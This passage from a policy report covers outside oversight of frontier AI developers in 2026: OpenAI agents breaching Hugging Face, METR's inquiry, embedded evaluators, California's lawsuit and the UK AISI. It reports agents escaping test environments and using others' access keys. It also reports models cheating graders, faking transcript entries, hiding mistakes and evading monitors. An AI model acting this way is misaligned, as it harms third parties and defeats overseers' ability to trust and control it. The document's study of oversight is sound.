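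Hugging Face caught the intrusion and cut the agents off on 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems, which agents had also broken into. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Axios covered that announcement in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

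Hugging Face discovered the attack and published it three days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause. Damage to OpenAI's own systems triggered that alert eight days after an agent first ran commands at Hugging Face. Once OpenAI made the connection, however, it told the public within a day. Hugging Face had not identified the source of the attack, so the public needed information from both companies.

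### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI published its technical report and METR published its findings on 26 August. METR's investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, which brought the total to six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

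The team received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask the company for what it needed. It also could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. To check how complete the data was, the team tried to find the agent that had written each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that it had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

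Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time, so the team handed most of the reading to AI agents and checked selected passages by hand. These AI readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR says it had to defer to them to a substantial extent, although it could not rule out that they had lied. Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while, such as when one reader missed a large amount of data as it prepared an early chart. Readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

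The transcripts were not fully reliable, because about 7 percent contained false entries that agents had inserted while practising ways to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only small, obvious trials but could not rule out subtler ones. It also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Government investigators with the same records and the same six days would have faced the same problems.

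The agreed scope excluded more from METR's review than gaps in the data did. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. They left out the warning signs in May, the break-in at OpenAI itself, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and its handling of the incident. METR therefore examined how the agents behaved but not why people failed to stop them. For that, the public has mainly OpenAI's own account.

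METR had limited editorial independence. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR could describe the terms of the work and say whether any important removals were unmarked, and it said none were.

METR also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing a fee removes one reason to be lenient, but an investigator that can only work when developers invite it still has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

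### The call for root-cause investigations

In a proposal dated 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR said that outsiders investigating an AI system's behaviour after an incident should find out whether the behaviour belongs to a wider pattern, whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced it. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of these questions.

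Such an investigation needs deep access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to get complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar things happened before. A more thorough study would remove parts of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes. This experiment comes closest to establishing a cause, because a pattern in the old records could have several explanations.

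OpenAI's own inquiry suggests why training matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some agents received rewards in training after using methods that OpenAI had not intended. One agent was supposed to recreate a program from scratch, but it exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and earned a reward. Rewarding a model for cheating makes it more likely to cheat again. Finding out how often this happened would require examining OpenAI's training records, which METR had no chance to do.

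OpenAI has accepted part of METR's programme. It agreed to the narrower inquiry and itself asked METR to examine the benchmark's role. METR had suggested that starting with narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. The framework has researchers report cases to OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI may publish cases before it has finished investigating or correcting them, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. The public should hear of problems sooner, but OpenAI's leaders still choose which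 ones to investigate. In November OpenAI agreed to open training data to four outside assessors, which is closer to what METR had asked for.

### How other incidents became public

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim rather than from OpenAI, and independent researchers uncovered more. In early September, a group called the Nightingale collective found that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had been posting messages to one another on an obscure German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported further discoveries on 9 September. Agents had made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and had used other people's exposed access keys to query an FBI website of public crime statistics. OpenAI faced criticism for not disclosing the German case itself.

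Developers have also reported their own failures. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems in tests. OpenAI published six cases with its framework in September.

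| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it was public | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta's models hacked real systems during tests | Months before disclosure | By 26 August | Meta |
| OpenAI's agents put task files on the public internet | April | 16 September | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model used an exposed access key without permission | Discovered 25 May | 16 September | OpenAI |
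| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, edited a chemistry wiki | May to July | 9 September | Independent researchers |
| OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites, as California alleges | June | By 16 November | California's attorney general, in a lawsuit |

The table also shows that some of this information came out slowly. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered its six cases. OpenAI found at least two of them on 25 May, 114 days before it published them. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after the fact. The wave of disclosures began only after Hugging Face had gone public, which suggests that outside exposure prompted it. But Anthropic and Meta may have reviewed their records after July and found failures they had missed, so their delays could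 reflect late detection rather than reluctance.

Outsiders can find incidents that leave traces outside the company, such as edits to a wiki or an intrusion into somebody's servers, but they have little chance of finding a failure that stays inside. OpenAI's six cases included models that wrote instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes from the user. OpenAI discovered this during training, and no journalist or victim could have noticed it. The public likewise learned of the earlier warning signs in the Hugging Face case from OpenAI, through a talk at a security conference on 5 August and a report three weeks later.

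KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. But state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. Their request, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, includes materials on any earlier incident in which OpenAI's models had entered other computer systems without authorisation.

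In response to an official inquiry, OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 incidents were public, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California accusa*. If both figures count the same kind of event, about two-thirds had remained private. OpenAI replies that most of the incidents were of low severity and that none reached the scale of the Hugging Face attack. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without the details. Because California had the power to demand answers, it got a number that independent researchers could not have worked out from traces on the web, and it did so without testing any models.

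### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escape, broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising secure testing and constant monitoring. The state argues that this conduct violates California's Unfair Competition Law and is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

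The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI pointed to its technical report, the organisations it had notified, its stronger safeguards and its disclosure framework. It also said it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report". This may refer to METR's work, but METR took no fee and did not examine most of what California complains about. OpenAI also disputes the charge of obstruction, saying it gave Bonta's office several technical briefings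 and answered its questions.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000, which would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. The state also seeks the profits from the alleged misconduct and orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, either of which could cost the company much more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted after the filing that no court had yet ruled on any of the allegations.

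## Outside assessors invited by the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to let outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. People in the industry call such assessors embedded evaluators. They work on the developer's premises and use some of its internal systems, whereas an ordinary outside assessor mostly sends queries to a model that is nearly ready for release. Altman said OpenAI's embedded evaluators would have "employee-like access".

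Tests on a finished model come too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models scheme against the people in charge of them, argued on 29 September that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR had reported a related problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. The model cheated and hid its misbehaviour rather clumsily, and OpenAI noticed. METR found this somewhat reassuring but warned that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to evade detection. Ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

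Embedding outside assessors at a developer improves their access, but the developer still picks them, negotiates the questions and can decline to invite them again. This gives the assessors a reason to be lenient.

### A trial run at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a version of this arrangement before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, the two researchers could study internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building.

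METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood agreed not to disclose the removed information themselves. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes.

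In about three weeks, two outsiders with good access found faults that the developer had missed. This is quite strong evidence for giving outsiders access, but weaker evidence for relying on them to inform the public, because readers of the summary cannot judge how serious the faults were or whether the repairs work.

### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of AI models. ITPro reported that OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord of September.

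| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
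| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear while a model is in training | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the longest of those whose length is public. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims from OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI claims that training did not reward models for subverting control, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal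 use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The last claim supports the other three, because a clean record in tests and daily use would show much less if a model could plan an attempt without leaving a trace in its reasoning.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review tests that OpenAI wrote, so it judges the quality of OpenAI's self-evaluation and does not replace it. It can also use some of its own tools and tests on the models it receives. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, in which Transluce would have broader access and learn how test results influence release decisions.

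METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines, choosing which records to search and designing experiments to draw out behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. But the assessment covers only one run, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on an agreement about its scope.

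Goodfire's role is harder to describe as oversight. OpenAI says the results are mainly for its own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal shows some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

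### Rules on interviews and publication

Employees can tell an assessor about problems that nobody wrote down. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee therefore cannot raise a concern through Apollo without the company's knowledge.

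When managers choose which employees an assessor interviews, the effect depends on what the managers know. Suppose that three of 100 employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviewed 20 employees chosen at random would have about a 49 percent chance of meeting at least one of the three. With 40 interviews, the chance would be 79 percent. If managers are unaware of the problem, their list may work about as well as a random one. If they know about it and want to hide it, they can leave out all three employees, however many interviews they allow.

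Apollo also may not publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records it has access to, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If the records do not settle the matter and OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot report what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that it asked for an attestation and did not get one, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

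The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong and readers can hold the company responsible for a formal statement. But the rule also lets the company veto evidence that exists only in its employees' memories, as evidence about why people made a decision often does.

Other terms protect the assessors. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, though it may withhold data for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. It also agreed not to remove confidential information from Apollo's reports simply because a finding is unwelcome. In a dispute over withheld data, Apollo would have to trust OpenAI's stated reason, because it would not have seen the data.

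Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a fuller procedure for disputes. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the work, and it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI granted and how any refusal affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

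The agreement forbids Transluce to publish what it finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exception is serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. Under Transluce's terms, the public could remain unaware of a similar model even if the assessors had studied it closely. The board committee would know, but it is part of the organisation under review.

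### Why critics say OpenAI broke its promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help an outsider find blind spots by pointing out what is missing.

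Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said that outside assessors get less access than employees. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them far more. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. All three have a personal quarrel with the company, so their account of its motives needs some caution, but their claim about access agrees with what Transluce wrote.

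As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments under the agreements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's August inquiry likewise didn't cover why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. Slack messages would be especially useful for answering questions like this, but less so for Apollo's question about training, where the most direct evidence is in the training records.

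Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each of them. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. It compares the assessors' agreements with a standard that METR published in October, under which outsiders running experiments on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This is narrower than full access, which few employees have.

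OpenAI defended its limits by telling NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its announcement said it had designed the procedures, with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. CNA notes that developers also fear an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. An assessor that works for several companies does create that risk, and OpenAI's rules include two common safeguards against it, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

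These reasons support some of the restrictions better than others. Secure devices and a check for trade secrets before publication protect the company while barely hindering the inquiry. A list of approved interviewees adds less protection if the assessors have already promised confidentiality, and it lets the company influence what the assessors hear. OpenAI can fairly call the agreements a first step, but they are not what Altman promised in September.

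A later dispute concerns whether OpenAI is honouring even the narrower terms. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI treated it as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said this could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. The article is a short secondary account and also says the terms had fallen short of Apollo's standards from the beginning, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI changed the agreement or the two sides read it differently. Either way, Apollo was able to complain in public, which an ordinary confidentiality agreement might have prevented.

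### METR's independence in practice

METR, the best-known outside assessor of frontier models, takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments. It still depends on them because it accepts model access and computing credits, as it did in the August investigation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all its assessors, though some decline. The compensation can be direct payment, credit for using its models, or both, so METR's free computing counts as compensation by OpenAI's own description. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. This policy protects an assessor's fee for the current work if it reports bad news, but OpenAI could still choose not to invite it again.

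OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing. In one, the assessor must get written approval before publishing anything, and OpenAI's confidential information includes the output of unreleased models and the assessor's own work with them. The terms of the agreement are also confidential. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from the version OpenAI has made generally available. An assessor that finds a danger shortly before launch therefore needs OpenAI's permission to warn the public in time to affect the release.

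METR says at the start of its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI, it says, that the review would check for confidential material and would not touch conclusions about safety. It says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

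The post suggests that OpenAI did not use its power of approval to make the model look good. METR tests a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. During these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws and broke the rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The post reported this prominently, and OpenAI approved it.

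The cheating made the measurement very uncertain. METR's usual method, which counts each attempt to cheat as a failure, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. A tester with an interest in the result could have reported only the figure that suited it without stating anything false.

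METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR can avoid these terms by testing models without their developers' help. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluation reports and marks those produced in partnership with a developer. Five of the reports from April 2025 to September 2026 were made in partnership, four with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. One report had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers whose models people can download. An assessor can test such models and publish the results as it likes, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model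 or to see any model's internal records.

Assessors have nonetheless won better terms over time. Under the contract excerpts of 2025, the agreement itself was secret, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions after their work in the summer of 2026. By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to publicly describe the limits on their work and explain how these affected their conclusions. Transluce will document its conditions using an AI Evaluator Forum standard. Readers of its report should be able to tell roughly how much to trust it, which is a gain even where access remains narrow.

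### Time for testing

The time available also affects how much outsiders can find. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, for outside testers as well as staff. Outside assessments tend to follow the launch schedule. METR's reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated 7 August 2025 and 22 September 2026, the days OpenAI and Anthropic launched those models. An assessor that needs two more weeks must either ask the developer to delay the launch or publish less complete results.

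Embedded work can last much longer because it need not end at a launch. In the August investigation, three people spent six days on site, or 18 person-days. Two people spent just over three weeks on the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, or about one and a half person-months. Apollo's six people will have four months, or 24 person-months if all of them work full time. That is within the 10 to 100 person-months that Stein and colleagues estimated for a future red-teaming exercise, though Apollo must cover four broad claims.

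More time helps only if the assessors can use it freely. With more days in August, METR's team could have read more of the transcripts itself and left fewer to AI agents. But the public could learn less from four months of work confined to one part of one model's training, which is how Meinke described Apollo's position, than from one month in which assessors were free to follow a lead.

### Ties to effective altruism

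Curi reported attacks on assessors with ties to effective altruism. The critics' worry is that an assessor from this background will interpret doubtful evidence as a sign of catastrophe, which has nothing to do with the developers.

The ties include funding. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant of $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, for Apollo's start-up costs in June 2023. The grant came under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Such a funder will naturally support people who take those risks seriously, and this affects which organisations exist to do the testing and which dangers they study. For example, an assessor with this outlook may put more effort into testing whether a model schemes than whether it gives poor medical advice.

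A shared outlook does not prove that an assessor's results are wrong, though, and METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against the suspicion in one case. An organisation determined to raise the alarm could have led with the figure of more than 270 hours. METR called the figure unreliable, judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals and described the evidence on OpenAI's monitoring as reassuring. Other critics might see these judgements as lenient towards a developer that METR depends on for access. One report cannot show which bias is stronger, and the two may not cancel out.

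Removing both biases by changing who pays would be difficult. An assessor that refuses developers' fees needs other funding, often from donors who care about AI risk, while one that takes fees has a commercial interest in being invited back. Apollo, which began with philanthropic support, became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, a company with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose alongside profit. Developers could reduce the influence of any one outlook by inviting assessors who disagree about the danger and letting each publish its methods and full results. The four agreements bring in different kinds of expertise, but all four assessors concentrate on alignment and monitoring.

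### How often developers respond to findings

Even an independent assessor with good access does little for safety if nobody acts on its findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, is an attempt to measure how often developers act on such findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler wrote it after collecting 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

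The authors divided the reports into 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and classified 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 also met the authors' predefined criteria for significant risk.

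For each of these 179 findings, they looked for a response by the company. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and was proportionate to the risk. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly to the finding. They found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154, or 86 percent.

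Developers may have acted on some of the 86 percent of significant risks that the study counts as undocumented. A company may have fixed a problem without saying so, or announced a new safeguard without naming the outsider who prompted it. It may have already known about the fault and been working on a repair. Companies sometimes have a good reason for silence, since a detailed description of a security fix can help attackers find systems that lack it.

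The general picture would change only if developers had silently fixed many of the problems. If they had fixed 40 of the 154, 114 of the 179 would still have gone without a response, or 64 percent. The share would fall below half only if they had fixed at least 65. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they did, so the study gives a fairly good measure of how little developers account for their actions, but only a loose upper estimate of how often they fail to act.

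After the summer monitoring review, for example, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the vulnerabilities, and it said publicly that their findings had helped strengthen its safeguards. Readers learned that OpenAI had made some repair but not what it was, and the two assessors had not checked it. Someone strictly coding developers' responses might classify this one as too vague to count, even if every patch works.

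Developers can properly document how they respond to outside assessors when they choose to. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anybody can download, OpenAI invited outsiders to review its method for estimating the worst harm a malicious user could cause with the model after training it further. OpenAI says their feedback changed the method. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Openness may have been easier because the outsiders were advising on a test rather than reporting a problem with a model, but a company could respond to safety findings in the same format.

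The study could only include published findings, which could bias its result in either direction. If an assessor privately reports a danger before launch and the developer fixes it, the public may never learn of the finding or the fix, so the study would miss some of the developers' best responses. It would also miss cases where a developer refused to let an assessor publish a finding, which may include some of the worst responses.

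The overall rate is of little help in choosing between public and private testers, because it combines findings from government institutes, academics and private evaluators. Separate rates would still need careful interpretation, since a government institute might get more responses because developers fear the state, it had better access, or it reported more serious faults. A fair comparison would have to match findings by severity and by how early the developer heard of them.

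The paper also documents policy uptake, its term for a response by policymakers, for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent. Only one case involved binding action. Governments therefore rarely compelled developers to act on published findings, including those of the governments' own institutes. Less formal effects can still matter. Boise State Public Radio mentions a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, which raised concern in the field and added to calls for new regulation, though no company had to change a model because of it.

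The Belfer Center study compares these arrangements with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Under such a system, a developer would have to answer each serious finding by a deadline, and someone else would check the repair. OpenAI's November agreements partly provide for access and publication, but the published terms do not allow any assessor to require OpenAI to fix a fault or delay a release.

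## The UK's AI Security Institute

In November 2023, Britain opened the first government institute for testing frontier models. The institute designs its own tests and runs them with its own staff and public money. But no British law entitles it to access a model, so it needs the developer's consent to test one before launch, as METR and Apollo do.

### From one researcher to more than a hundred

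The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in autumn 2023, according to *ai governance update*, a blog by the law firm Bristows. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became AISI's chair, recalls in its *Fourth progress report* that the ministry for science and technology employed one AI researcher when he arrived in government in June 2023.

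The Bletchley Park summit that month produced two agreements. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a general declaration on AI safety. A smaller group of 11 countries agreed with the leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to collaborate on safety evaluations. AISI's access to unreleased models began with this second agreement, which gave it no legal right to that access. Early in 2024 the Chancellor announced that AISI had tested a frontier model before its release.

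The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It now lists over 100, with funding of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Even so, AISI's technical staff, who also do research, would barely meet Stein and colleagues' lowest staffing estimate for an American public body.

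AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that ministry. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists AISI among the functions that the Office took over. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Losing staff would be especially damaging for AISI, which pays less than the companies competing for the same people.

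### One evaluation, from access to report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how the institute worked in its first year. AISI begins by choosing a model likely to match or surpass the best available, using training compute as a rough guide, though it concedes that this method can miss other dangerous models. It then needs access from the developer, preferably before release.

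Next, AISI's staff work out how the model could contribute to harm. If they are worried about an inexperienced criminal, for example, they should give the model requests that an inexperienced person would write, which they can take from recorded conversations. AISI also wants to define in advance which results would show that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but said it was still working towards this.

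The testing itself has three tiers, and a worrying or surprising result in one leads to the next.

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run many automated question sets and tasks | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailor their methods to the model, devise new attacks on its safeguards and bring in some experts | One to two weeks |
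| Elevated | Carry out full expert red-teaming, and sometimes compare how well people do a task with and without the model | Several weeks |

Testing a model in all three tiers takes a month or more. If a developer grants access two weeks before launch, AISI has time for little beyond the light tier. The tiers save effort but also miss some dangers. If the light tests flagged 80 percent of dangerous models and the standard tests confirmed 90 percent of those, AISI would catch only 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). AISI says it is "a key open scientific question" how well the lighter tests predict the results of the more intensive ones.

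To elicit a model's abilities, the testers vary its instructions and settings, give it software tools, and sometimes train it further or get round its safeguards. They tune these methods on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, because tuning them on the test itself would exaggerate the model's ability. AISI does not claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could.

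Scoring is simple when a task has a definite end, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer. For open-ended answers, AISI has another AI model apply a marking scheme written by specialists, and it calibrates that model against human experts' scores. To interpret the results, AISI compares them with those of people or earlier models.

AISI can tell the developer which attacks on its safeguards succeeded, and it informs ministers and officials about the risks. In *Our First Year*, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the institute cannot publish everything because its results often contain sensitive material. They added that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. AISI controls the design, evidence and judgement in its own evaluations, but only the developer decides what to do about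 the results.

### Weaknesses in GPT-5's safeguards

The clearest benefit of AISI's early access came in 2025. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before the model's release. OpenAI's own testing had left these weaknesses in place.

CEPA's article probably overstates the danger. A gap in a safeguard lets someone get an answer the model should have refused, but building a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill. The article's author held a Google policy fellowship, and Google is one of the developers AISI tests, though that gives her no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI. The Belfer Center's count of documented responses could easily leave out a repair like this one.

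### Cyber tests from April to December 2026

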